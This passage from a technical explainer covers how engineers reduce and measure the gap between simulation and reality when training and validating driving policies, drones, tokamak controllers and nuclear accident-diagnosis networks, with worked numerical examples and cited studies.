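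The researchers then trained a model on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and videos from an accident collection. It generated a collision in 86 per cent of the crash scenes. It also generated collisions in 8 per cent of uneventful clips from the accident collection, compared with 2 per cent for each of the other models. In clips from a routine driving collection, it did so no more than 1 per cent of the time.

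The difference affected decisions on a real road. The team drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart and used each model to compare the results of braking and continuing at 30 moments before the dummy started to cross and 30 afterwards. Before the crossing, decisions based on Vista were always right, while those based on the new model were right 90 per cent of the time and braked slightly too early in the other three cases. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model's predictions always favoured braking, but Vista's did so in only 30 per cent of cases. Six trials at low speed are a small sample, but they show that a world model can make a dangerous action look safe.

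*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a driving policy had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios after training in Xiaomi's world model, although the company measured both in simulation.

### The dispute over events that nobody has recorded

Developers argue that neither replayed recordings nor road tests can supply the events they need. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), engineers at Baidu, which runs robotaxis in 28 cities, say that traffic in a replay doesn't respond to the car and that nobody can schedule a child running into the road. Baidu drives more than 700,000 kilometres with safety operators before releasing each version of its software. Even if a test of that length produced no dangerous situations, the rule of three would show only that they occur less than about once in 230,000 kilometres.

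Critics object that generated scenes reflect what engineers think to request. Waymo's examples include a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus and a flooded cul-de-sac, but few people would think of a mailbox standing where a traffic cone usually stands, which confused a driving model in tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues. Thinking of a hazard also doesn't ensure that the car can handle it, and Waymo has had to recall robotaxis over problems with flooded roads.

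Another objection is that generated scenes have no known real-world frequency. An importance weight requires the event's real probability, which nobody knows for a lion in a street. If a car crashes in 3 of 10,000 generated encounters with lions, its developers cannot convert that rate into crashes per million miles.

Simulated drivers may also behave unrealistically. The chief technology officer of Pony.ai, another robotaxi company, says in KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate* that real drivers may yield, hesitate, accelerate or hold their position. A system trained without those responses learns to act in what the article calls "an incomplete fiction".

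Because of these objections, developers can't use generated scenes to estimate crash rates, but they can still use them to find defects. If a car hits a clearly visible pedestrian it had time to avoid, its developers have something to fix, however rare the scene. Generated scenes are also useful for training if the hazards in them behave realistically. Developers can rely less on their own imagination by taking ideas from insurance claims, other companies' incident reports and dashcam videos, but they can't know how many kinds of event nobody has reported or imagined.

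### Filtering out implausible scenes

A generated scene may contain a lorry that turns on the spot or a crash that no driver could have avoided. World Engine first adjusts each vehicle's path so that a real vehicle could follow it. It then rejects scenes that begin with an unavoidable collision or in which a vehicle leaves the permitted road area. It keeps generating scenes until it has, for example, ten acceptable variations of an incident or has failed 30 times in a row.

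Strict filters can remove realistic hazards from the generated data. For example, a rule that every vehicle must stay on the road excludes a driver who loses control and crosses the verge. Engineers can check for this by running the filter on recorded crashes, and should relax any rule that rejects one.

Whether a crash is avoidable can depend on where the scene starts. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, a car travelling at 20 metres per second cannot stop in time, because it needs more than 31 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a brake delay of 0.3 seconds. At 10 metres per second it needs only 9.4 metres. The car therefore learns little about braking from a scene that starts when the pedestrian appears, but it can learn to slow down when it passes parked vans if the scene starts a few seconds earlier.

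Video from a world model needs another check because it may not match its label. If the model leaves out a pedestrian included in its instructions, a policy trained on the clip may learn to brake on an empty road. Engineers can run an object detector on the clip and discard it if a requested road user is missing, although the detector will also make some mistakes.

### Choosing the share of rare events

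A policy may overestimate how often emergencies happen if they are much more common in its training data than in reality. In the earlier example, a dangerous cut-in occurred in one real encounter out of 10,000 but in one simulated encounter out of ten. Suppose drivers about to cut in dangerously are 100 times more likely than others to drift towards the lane marking. About 1 per cent of the cars that drift would then cut in dangerously in reality, compared with about 92 per cent in the simulated data. A policy trained on those data could learn to brake hard for every car that drifts.

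Engineers can apply the importance weights during training as well, so that each example counts according to its real frequency, but the rare events then count for very little again, which defeats the purpose of generating them. Engineers can instead add scenes that look dangerous but end safely, such as a car that drifts and then returns to its lane, to help the policy learn what distinguishes these from scenes that end badly. The Wisconsin researchers did something similar when they included uneventful clips from the accident collection.

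The reward also affects how cautious a policy becomes. World Engine gives no reward if the car hits another moving road user. Otherwise, the main part of the reward is an average weighted 5 for progress, 5 for staying more than a second from a collision, and 2 for comfort. A car that never moves can score (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.58, the same as a car that makes full progress but comes within a second of a collision. The developers found that giving progress and safety equal weight helped to prevent both extremes. They also penalised the model for departing too far from how it drove before.

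A high success rate can result from excessive caution, because a car that stops may avoid every collision in a four-second test. In the nuPlan experiment, training on synthetic replays raised the success rate in risky scenes from 73.7 to 87.2 per cent, but the progress score fell from 46.7 to 32.5. The score on ordinary scenes also fell, from 85.6 to 82.6. The full World Engine achieved a slightly higher success rate without lowering the progress score, and raised the score on ordinary scenes to 89.0.

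No single ratio suits every system. Huawei's software trained on five ordinary clips for each generated one, while the Wisconsin team used about equal numbers of clips from its two collections. But the Wisconsin model had to show what would happen next, not drive, so its ratio is a poor guide for a driving policy. Engineers can train several versions of a policy with different shares of rare events, then test each one on rare scenes and ordinary recorded driving held out from training. They can set a limit on unnecessary braking before looking at the results, then choose the version within that limit that has the fewest failures in rare scenes.

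## Training a policy to work despite simulator errors

Engineers can't remove every simulator error, so they also train policies in ways that make the remaining errors less harmful. They can fit the simulator to measurements, train across many versions of it, correct it with a little real data, or keep the policy away from situations the simulator reproduces badly. They can also mix real examples into the training data or let the policy continue learning after deployment. Each method suits a different kind of error, and many projects combine several.

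### Fitting the simulator to measurements

Sometimes a simulator has the right equations but the wrong constants. Engineers can then give the real machine a series of commands, record what it does, and give the simulated machine the same commands. They adjust the simulator's parameters θ until the two recordings agree as closely as possible, usually by minimising

Σ_t ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t; θ)‖²

where x(t) is the measured quantity, such as the machine's position, at time t.

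The tests have to differ enough to separate the parameters. In the earlier braking example, a stop in 9.4 metres from 10 metres per second could mean slow brakes and good grip or fast brakes and poor grip. A second stop from 20 metres per second would distinguish the two. The car needs 31.5 metres if the delay is 0.3 seconds and the friction coefficient is 0.8, but 35.4 metres if they are 0.1 seconds and 0.61. However, if the engineer records 32.5 metres when the true distance is 31.5, the fitted friction coefficient falls from 0.80 to about 0.74.

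Fitting goes wrong when the simulator lacks a mechanism, because the fitted parameters then compensate for its absence. Suppose the real car has the 0.3-second delay but the simulator has none. The simulator can still match the stop from 10 metres per second if the friction is set to 0.54. But it predicts a stop in 2.4 metres from 5 metres per second, when the real car needs 3.1, and in 85 metres from 30 metres per second, when the real car needs 66. An engineer can catch this by fitting the slow and fast tests separately. The stop from 20 metres per second would give a friction of 0.65 instead of 0.54, and a change in the fitted friction with speed is a sign that the simulator lacks a mechanism.

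Fitting the simulator's constants to real measurements is a good first step when only a few are unknown and safe tests can reveal them. It helps much less with accidents, because engineers can't break a working reactor's coolant pipe to measure the flow.

### Training across many simulators

Often there is no single right value to fit. Tyre grip changes with the weather, and two robots from the same factory differ slightly. In domain randomisation, the training program draws a new set of simulator properties ξ, such as friction, mass, delay and lighting, before each run. The policy has to do well on average over all of them:

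π* = argmax_π E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [ J(π, ξ) ]

J(π, ξ) is the expected score of policy π in a simulator with properties ξ, which the engineers draw from the distribution p(ξ). A policy that relies on one exact friction value scores badly in most of these simulators, so training discourages that reliance.

The width of the range strongly affects the policy's behaviour. For example, if a car travels at 20 metres per second with a brake delay of 0.3 seconds, and the engineers vary the friction only between 0.75 and 0.85, the policy can learn to start braking about 33 metres before a crossing, which is enough in every simulator. On a wet road with a friction of 0.5, the real car needs 47 metres and overruns by nearly 14. If the range extends down to 0.1, roughly the grip of ice, stopping can take 210 metres. If the policy has no way to identify which simulator it is in and is heavily penalised for overrunning,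 it will start braking 210 metres before the crossing even on a dry road, or drive slowly everywhere.

Giving the policy memory can reduce this excessive caution. The policy can then estimate the grip from how the car responded the last time it braked, and adjust.

Maximising the average success rate across simulators can also favour a policy that fails in rare conditions. A policy that always succeeds in 99 out of 100 simulators but always crashes in the one with an icy road has an average success rate of 99 per cent. It therefore scores higher than a more careful policy that succeeds 98 per cent of the time in every simulator. Engineers can instead optimise the average over the few per cent of simulators where the policy performs worst, although the resulting policy will be more cautious.

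The classic evidence is *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand to one requested position after another. They then ran each policy ten times on the real hand and counted the successful turns before it dropped the block or got stuck. The policy trained with everything randomised averaged 18.8 turns in a row, compared with 3.5 when only the physics was left unrandomised and 1.1 with no randomisation. But training with full randomisation took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about three years without any.

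In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) tested how widely to vary simulator parameters. They fitted a simulator to real racing drones, then trained controllers with the fitted values varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The controllers trained without variation failed on the real drones. More variation made the controllers more robust but slower, so the best range depends on how bad a crash is compared with lost speed. A sensible starting range covers the uncertainty left after fitting, plus changes such as wear.

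Domain randomisation suits properties that engineers can name but can't measure exactly, such as friction. It can't add a mechanism that the simulator lacks, so varying friction won't produce a jammed valve if the simulator doesn't model jamming.

### Self-play in simulated traffic

Other road users can supply variety too. In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars, so each car has to cope with others that are still learning and making mistakes. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without any recordings of human drivers. They also varied the cars' size and handling, and how strongly each driver valued goals such as comfort.

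Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open version in December 2026 (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*). Its policy is a small network with 3.8 million parameters and no memory. They trained it for a trillion steps on CARLA maps, using only synthetic data, then tested it on nuPlan's recorded drives without further training. The table gives its scores out of 100, both with simulated traffic that reacts to the car and with traffic that replays the recording.

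| Planner | How it learned | Reactive traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | 93.8 | Not reported |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning, tuned for nuPlan | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| OpenGigaflow | Self-play | 91.8 | 87.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 76.1 | 84.6 |

In reactive traffic, OpenGigaflow beat both imitation learners and came within about two points of the leaders. Because its training traffic contained no recorded human behaviour, this result supports the view that variety can matter more than realism. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the policy also had an enormous amount of practice and nobody has published a version with the same practice and less variety.

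The policy scored about four points lower in replayed traffic than in reactive traffic, while the four other planners with results for both scored higher in replayed traffic. A policy trained only among responsive drivers may learn to expect other drivers to make room.

OpenGigaflow also scored 90 on a CARLA benchmark called longest6, close to GIGAFLOW's 92, but the benchmark's routes run through CARLA towns, which supplied OpenGigaflow's training maps. On a newer version of the benchmark it scored 61, below a rule-based planner's 73. In one self-play scenario its cars drove about 680,000 kilometres between infractions. Charraut and colleagues caution that this figure comes from familiar maps and from driving among copies of the same policy.

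These benchmarks test planning, and none of them takes place on a public road. The software is given the positions of other road users, so it doesn't have to find them in camera images. The results are therefore evidence that a policy can learn to plan in simple, varied traffic, but they do not show that a car using it would be safe.

### Correcting the simulator with real data

When engineers have the machine but lack good equations for part of its behaviour, they can learn the missing part from recordings. At each moment in a real run, they start the simulator from the recorded state s_t, apply the recorded action a_t and compare its prediction with what happened next:

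r_t = s_{t+1} − f_sim(s_t, a_t)

Researchers fit a function g to the differences between the real next states and the ones the simulator predicts. They then continue training the policy in the corrected simulator, where taking action a in state s leads to the next state f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a). Learning a correction takes much less data than learning a whole simulator, since the simulator's equations already predict most of the system's behavior.

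Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, is a well-known example of the method. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) described it in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They trained a policy in simulation for 100 million steps, then flew it on the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They used the recordings to build two corrections to the simulator. One added the errors that the drone made when estimating its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the other adjusted the forces that the simulator got wrong. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps with both corrections.

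Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a course with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. With only 25 races, its true winning rate could plausibly be from about 39 to 79 per cent, so its wins do not show that it was the better racer overall. Four of its ten losses came from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent.

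Swift raced on the researchers' own course, and its vision system relied on the surroundings looking as they had in training. In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology, where Ferede and colleagues work, beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, on a course its developers did not control.

Further training can make a learned correction out of date. If the improved policy flies faster than the one that collected the data, it reaches speeds at which g must extrapolate, and it may learn to exploit the resulting errors. Engineers can reduce this risk by repeating the flights, fitting and training until the policy no longer changes much. This is practical for a small drone, but not for a machine that could kill someone if an early flight goes wrong.

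### Keeping away from what the simulator gets wrong

Some errors are too hard to correct but easy to avoid. Engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward wherever they do not trust the simulator:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of how wrong the simulator could be, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Specialists can supply u by marking the conditions that their equations handle badly. Learned simulators can also estimate it. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained several on the same data, had each estimate the uncertainty of its own predictions, and used the largest estimate as u. The penalty also helps limit the accumulation of errors over long tasks, because it keeps the policy in conditions where the simulator's error at each step is small.

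The best-known example comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic coils, and a plasma that drifts can damage the vessel. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes a controller trained in simulation for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The controller read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The researchers knew that their simulator was unreliable for some plasma states, so they chose rewards and conditions for ending a simulated run early to keep the policy away from those states. They also fitted the simulated power supply delays to measurements and varied uncertain plasma properties during training. On the real machine, the controller produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

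The early controller was not very precise and took a long time to train. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) improved its shape accuracy by up to 65 per cent in simulation and cut the training time for a new task to a third or less. Tests on TCV supported the simulated results. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a related idea at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a network on past experiments to predict an instability that can end a run, then trained a controller to avoid states with a high predicted risk. The TCV controller instead avoided states that the simulator could not reproduce.

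Avoiding states that the simulator models poorly works only if the task can be done without entering them. A fusion experiment can keep to plasmas that its physicists understand, but a car cannot always avoid skidding. If a disturbance pushes the machine into an avoided state, the policy has had almost no practice there. A learned simulator's uncertainty estimate is also an imperfect warning, because several simulators trained on the same data can all make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

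### Mixing simulated and real examples

Engineers training a fault detector for industrial machines often have plenty of real data from healthy machines but only a few real faults. They can add simulated faults to make up for the shortage. The review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes work on fuel cells in which training on a mix of real and simulated data worked better than training on real data alone, and the advantage grew as real data became scarcer.

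Adding simulated data to real data can also make a detector worse. *FactoryNet* (2026), a dataset of recordings from industrial robots, includes tests of fault detectors trained on simulated robot arms that had not been fitted to real ones. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a faulty episode above a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a real UR3 arm, the detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.58. Even training on a simulation of the same model of arm gave only 0.49. Adding simulated episodes to 200 real ones lowered the score from 0.686 to 0.583.

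The imbalance between the two sources explains much of that loss. If a training set has 200 real episodes and 9,800 simulated ones, the real ones carry 2 per cent of the weight. When *FactoryNet* gave both sources equal weight, the detector scored 0.681, compared with 0.676 for real data alone, which is not a significant difference. Equal weighting removed the loss, but the data from the unfitted simulator still did not help.

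Another common approach is to train on simulated data first and finish on a mixture of simulated and real data. *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for faults in bearings. A network first learns from a large set of simulated vibrations. Another step then makes its representations of simulated and real signals more alike. Finally, the network trains on real data for healthy bearings and a mixture of real and adjusted simulated data for faulty ones.

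If all the healthy examples are real and most of the faulty ones are simulated, a network can score well by learning to recognise simulated data, and it would then classify a real faulty bearing as healthy. Aligning the simulated and real data reduces the difference between them but may not remove it. Engineers can guard against this error by including simulated healthy examples and by testing only on real faults kept out of training.

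### Adapting after deployment

Some mismatches with the simulator appear only after deployment, for example when a joint wears or the ground freezes. A policy that keeps learning on the real machine can adjust to them, but it learns partly by making mistakes.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) limits the learned policy's mistakes with a second controller based on physics. Engineers define a safe region, such as a body tilt of less than 20 degrees for a walking robot, and a smaller region inside it, such as a tilt of up to 14 degrees. The learned policy controls the robot and learns by trial and error within the smaller region. When the robot reaches the edge of the smaller region, the physics-based controller takes over and brings it back. The gap between the two limits allows for delays in the sensors, computer and motors.

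The policy also learns from the physics-based controller's rescues. The program stores the two controllers' experience separately and draws more on the rescues as the robot gets closer to danger. In the simplest version, when the robot is 60 per cent of the way up the danger scale, three of every five training examples come from the rescues. This makes up for the scarcity of near misses in ordinary operation. The team tested the design in simulation and on a real four-legged robot.

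The arrangement is safe only if the physics-based controller can always return the machine to a safe state in time, which is hard to ensure on ice or after damage. Adaptation also changes the software that engineers tested before deployment, so any safety guarantee has to cover every policy that adaptation could produce. It does not help with events that happen only once, so a reactor operator cannot rely on a diagnosis program that has to learn from its first real coolant leak.

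### Diagnosing accidents at nuclear plants

Nuclear accident diagnosis is a severe case because engineers have real data from normal operation but almost none from accidents. Operators of the APR-1400, a Korean reactor, have limited time to choose the right one of about 200 sub-procedures for abnormal events (Cho and Lee, 2023, *The Compatible Abnormality Diagnosis Model in the distinct Nuclear Power Plants*). A program that recognised the event could save them time. Researchers train such programs on data from operator-training simulators or from physics codes that calculate the flow of heat and water.

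Cho and Lee compared simulators of two similar reactors, both 1,400-megawatt designs with the same number of cooling loops. Some readings started from different levels, changed by different amounts and took different times to recover. A program that learns absolute values from one plant may therefore misinterpret readings from another.

Wood, Montana and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation for Fault Detection in Civil Nuclear Plants*, measured how much accuracy a network loses in detecting very small coolant leaks when it is used on a different plant from the one it was trained on. They simulated three plants in RELAP5, a widely used reactor code: a large plant that had run at reduced power in its first year, the same plant after a year at full power and with faster pumps, and a much smaller 50-megawatt plant. A network trained on labelled leaks and normal runs from the first plant was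 right in 93.4 per cent of cases there, 78.0 per cent on the second plant and 45.6 per cent on the small one, where it classified almost all normal operation as faulty.

The team then used domain adaptation, which needs only normal data from the new plant. The network converts readings from both plants into internal features. It is trained to classify the first plant's data correctly while keeping the distributions of the two plants' features similar. If this works, the boundary it learned between normal and faulty data at the first plant also applies at the second. The best versions reached about 91 per cent on the second plant and 90 per cent on the small one.

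The average doesn't show that, on the large plants, most of the networks missed every simulated break in the secondary circuit, which carries steam to the turbine. Only one type of network caught a few, but it also misclassified some normal runs. Each simulated run lasted 1,000 seconds, and a year has about 31,500 periods of that length, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean about 32 false alarms a year.

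Matching the distributions also has a general weakness. If the first plant's data include many accidents and the new plant's include none, a perfect match would make some of the new plant's normal readings look like accidents.

### Learning trends and prototypes

Another approach is to use inputs that differ less between plants. In a coolant leak the pressure falls at any plant, though not from the same level or at the same rate. Lee and Kim (2022), in *Concept of Robust AI with Meta-Learning for Accident Diagnosis*, built a program around such trends. It draws a small graph of the last two minutes for each of 15 readings, coloured to show whether the value is above or below normal, and combines the graphs into one picture. A neural network f turns each picture x into a short list of numbers. During training, the network learns to place pictures of the same accident close together and pictures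 of different accidents far apart. The program then averages the n_k examples of each accident k into a prototype:

c_k = (1/n_k) Σ f(x_i)

To diagnose a new event, it finds the prototype with the smallest distance ‖f(x) − c_k‖².

Lee and Kim trained the program on a simulator of a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor and tested it on a different simulator, PCTRAN, set up as an APR-1400. They also trained an ordinary neural network for comparison. On the training simulator, the ordinary network was 99.8 per cent accurate and the prototype program 96.0. On PCTRAN, the ordinary network failed on most events other than coolant leaks. The prototype program diagnosed normal operation, coolant leaks and ruptured steam-generator tubes correctly every time. It recognised breaks in the main steam line outside the containment building but failed on those inside. Steam released inside raises the pressure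 and temperature there, as a coolant leak does, which may explain the confusion.

A later version, *Event diagnosis method for a nuclear power plant using meta-learning* (2024), diagnosed all 117 test scenarios correctly, again on simulators.

Cho and Lee used a simpler form of the same idea. They trained networks to recognise normal operation and ten different faults, then tested them on simulated data with shifted levels, altered rates of change and added noise. With alterations of around 5 per cent, a plain network was 9.4 per cent accurate, about the same as guessing among 11 options. A network that received only the change in each reading was 94.7 per cent accurate. Sorting each change into overlapping categories, from a large fall to a large rise, raised accuracy to 99.0 per cent. When the alterations were twice as large, accuracy was 94.6 per cent.

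These figures depend on an advantage that operators would not have, which is knowing exactly when the fault began. The program subtracted each reading just before the fault from the reading a minute later, and the researchers had started every fault at the same second. In a real plant, a separate method would have to detect the start, and a slow leak might not have a clear one.

### Knowledge distillation

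Knowledge distillation trains a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher" network as well as on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher gives a case a 90 per cent probability of being a coolant leak, 7 per cent of being a tube rupture and 3 per cent of being a steam-line break. The ordinary label contains only "coolant leak". The teacher's probabilities also contain the information that this leak looks more like a tube rupture than a steam-line break. To make the smaller probabilities count for more, the program softens them with a temperature τ:

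q_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

where z_i is the teacher's raw score for accident i. With τ = 3, the probabilities in the example become about 57, 24 and 18 per cent.

Chae, Kim and Koo proposed this for accident diagnosis in *Robust Nuclear Power Plant AI Modeling* (2023). They trained the teacher on PCTRAN and planned to compare teacher and student on two other simulators, one of a similar plant and one of a different type. They expected the student to be more robust because it would fit the details of the training data less closely. They reported no accuracy figures, so the benefit remains a hypothesis. It may also be small, because the teacher was trained on only one simulator and its probabilities contain no information about how another plant behaves.

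### A second simulator in place of the plant

All these tests use another simulator, or altered data from the same one, in place of a real plant. In the summary of *Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning*, the second simulator "is considered an actual plant". A program that fails such a test will probably also fail in a real plant, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will work there.

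Two simulators can give similar results and both be far from the real plant. Suppose pressure falls by 20 units after a leak in one simulator and by 22 in the other. A program that handles both has been shown to tolerate a difference of only 2 units. If both teams used the same outdated formula for flow through a crack, the real pressure might fall by 35, which the test did not cover. The three simulated plants of Wood and colleagues even run in the same code, and every break in them opens instantly.

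Simulators also tend to be unrealistic in the same ways, with working sensors, clean data and operators who do nothing unexpected. The claim that trends are nearly identical in a simulator and a real plant has the same weakness, because Lee and Kim illustrated it by comparing a simple simulator with a more accurate one. They acknowledged that neither set of data came from a real plant. By the rule of three, the 117 correct diagnoses give an upper bound of about 2.6 per cent on the error rate, but only for scenarios drawn in the same way from the same simulators.

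### Measured reactor noise

Some researchers have also used measurements from working reactors. Kollias, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for analysis of real nuclear plant data*, studied neutron noise, the small fluctuations in a reactor's neutron level. A vibrating fuel assembly or control rod changes the pattern of this noise at detectors throughout the core. The team simulated such disturbances at every possible location in two reactors, one Swiss and one German, and trained a network to identify and locate each disturbance. On new simulated cases with up to 15 disturbances at once, the network's accuracy ranged from about 82 to 100 per cent, depending on the type.

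To apply the network to real measurements, the team also trained it on tasks that need no labels. They rotated or flipped the map of detector readings, or removed one detector, and trained the network to identify the change. They used simulated and real data together so that the network would represent both similarly. The network's output then indicated several disturbances in the German reactor.

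Nobody knows whether the network was right, because nobody knows what was vibrating inside that core. Kollias and colleagues describe the results as "yet to be fully validated". In support, they note that another of their methods found the same type of disturbance two grid positions away in each direction. However, both methods compare the measurements with the same kind of simulation, so an error in the simulation could make both wrong. Unlike the accident studies, the work does test whether a network trained in simulation can process real detector signals at all. Small research reactors could provide known answers, since their staff can make a fuel rod vibrate on purpose.

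A program can also learn to detect anomalies without simulated faults. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) concerns SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor with no labelled examples of anomalies. Its method learns what normal measurements look like and flags departures from them. This avoids simulator errors, but a program trained only on normal operation can't identify which accident is under way.

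### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what engineers know about the mismatch and which real data they can collect safely.

| Mismatch | Method to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Right equations, wrong constants | Fit the parameters to measurements | Constants can absorb the effect of a missing mechanism |
| Property that varies between machines or days, such as grip | Domain randomisation | Too narrow a range misses reality, and too wide a range makes the policy timid |
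| Other people's behaviour is hard to predict | Self-play with varied drivers | Simulated drivers may be more accommodating than real ones |
| Effect too complicated for equations but present in recordings, such as airflow | Learned correction | Unreliable outside the recorded conditions |
| States that the simulator is known to reproduce badly | Penalty for entering them | The policy gets no practice there, and some tasks can't avoid them |
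| Few real faults but a fitted simulator | Mixed training with balanced weights | The network may learn to tell simulated data from real data |
| New plant with normal data but no accidents | Domain adaptation or trends as inputs | Nobody can check the result on a real accident |
| Slow change in use, such as wear | Adaptation with a backup controller | The backup has to work in every state the machine can reach |
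| Mechanism that nobody has thought of | None of these methods | Engineers have to discover it through real tests or incidents |

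## Testing the simulator against reality

Better training can make a policy less sensitive to simulator errors, but engineers still need to know whether they can trust a simulated test result. They find out by running the same tests in the simulator and in the real world.

### Planning the comparison

Engineers should begin by writing down the claim the simulator has to support. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that finding failures, comparing two versions of the software, deciding whether one version passes and estimating its accident risk all need different evidence. A simulator that makes every stopping distance 10 per cent too long may still rank two versions correctly, but it could fail a car that would really stop in time. A useful claim is narrow enough to test, such as that a car that passes the simulated crossing-pedestrian test will also pass the real test on a dry road in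 daylight at up to 20 metres per second.

The quantities that matter depend on the claim being tested. For a claim that a car will stop safely for a pedestrian, they include when the car first detects the pedestrian, how long the brakes take to respond and how far from the pedestrian the car stops. Engineers should decide how much error they can accept in each one before they see any results. If the car has to stop at least 2 metres from the pedestrian and the simulated car stops 3 metres away, an error of more than 1 metre could turn a pass into a failure.

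The easiest comparison leaves out the driving policy. Engineers send a real car's recorded brake and steering commands to the simulated car, as they do when fitting a simulator. Any difference in how the two cars move must come from the vehicle model, the road or the starting conditions. Engineers can also test the simulated camera by running the car's object detector on a real photograph and a simulated image of the same scene. These tests help locate an error, but they can't show what happens when the policy reacts to it.

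A paired run is the same scenario carried out once in simulation and once in reality, with the policy in control both times. Engineers must align the two recordings in time before comparing them. If one recording starts 0.2 seconds late, a car travelling at 20 metres per second will appear 4 metres out of place even when the two runs are identical.

The pairs should cover the system's operating limits, the conditions in which it is approved to work. Three speeds, three road surfaces and two levels of light make 18 combinations, so five repeats of each would take 90 real runs. It makes sense to add extra runs near the boundary between passing and failing, where a small error can change the result. Engineers also need pairs they did not use to fit the simulator, because it can match the stops used to fit it and still be badly wrong at other speeds, as in the earlier braking example.

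Repeating the real runs matters because real results vary too. If a car fails a borderline test half the time, two real runs of that test will disagree half the time, and no simulator could be expected to match a real run more often than that.

Finally, engineers apply the same pass mark to both runs and check whether the results match, because runs with similar measurements can still differ in whether they pass. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond in the simulator and 0.35 in reality. From 20 metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the simulated car stops in 31.5 metres and the real one in 32.5. If a pedestrian is 32 metres away, the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits the pedestrian at nearly 3 metres per second. If the pedestrian is 60 metres away, both cars stop in time even if the simulated stopping distance is wrong by 10 metres.

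### False confidence and false alarms

A simulated test gives false confidence if the system passes it but fails the same test in reality, and a false alarm if the system fails it but passes in reality. The table shows invented results for 200 paired runs of a braking test.

| | Real run passes | Real run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated run passes | 172 | 6 (false confidence) |
| Simulated run fails | 8 (false alarm) | 14 |

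The verdicts agree in 186 of the 200 pairs, or 93 per cent, but a simulator that passed every run would agree with reality in 90 per cent. The overall failure rates are close, at 11 per cent in simulation and 10 per cent in reality, but the simulator missed 6 of the 20 real failures, or 30 per cent. Of the 22 simulated failures, 8 were false alarms, so more than a third of the engineers' investigations would have concerned defects that did not appear on the road.

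The number of real failures limits what engineers can learn from such a table. With 6 missed out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of failures missed runs from about 12 to 54 per cent. Even if the simulator had reproduced all 20, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit would be about 15 per cent, by the rule of three. Adding 1,000 easy runs that pass both in simulation and in reality would raise the agreement to nearly 99 per cent without changing the share of failures missed.

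Engineers can reduce false confidence by making the simulated test stricter, for example by requiring the car to stop a metre earlier, but this will also cause more false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept more false alarms where missed failures are more serious, and they want developers to report how often each error occurs. Engineers can also improve an estimate of the real failure rate by combining paired runs with many simulated runs, which requires separate statistical methods.

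### What driving researchers have measured

Few published studies contain enough information to fill in such a table. In their October 2026 mapping of 235 studies on testing automated driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 179 (76 per cent) tried to reduce the reality gap and 222 (94 per cent) reported some way of measuring it or validating their method. But only 132 compared simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions, only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported how often the system passed or failed, or how often a driver had to take over.

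Sixty-one studies combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. Nine of them used at least three of the mapping's four main kinds, and three of those nine used all four. To trace a wrong verdict to a particular simulator error, researchers would have to change one property of the simulator at a time and follow the effects.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that visual resemblance does not prove that test verdicts agree. The distorted ultrasound simulators showed the same danger. Eight of the studies still relied only on comparing images or the features that software extracts from them. Most of the research is also hard to check, because 188 studies released no code, data or other material.

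These figures describe peer-reviewed research published since 2018. The mapping shows how little evidence outsiders have, but companies may run many paired tests that they never publish, so it doesn't measure how well the industry checks its simulators.

### Repeating simulated failures on real machines

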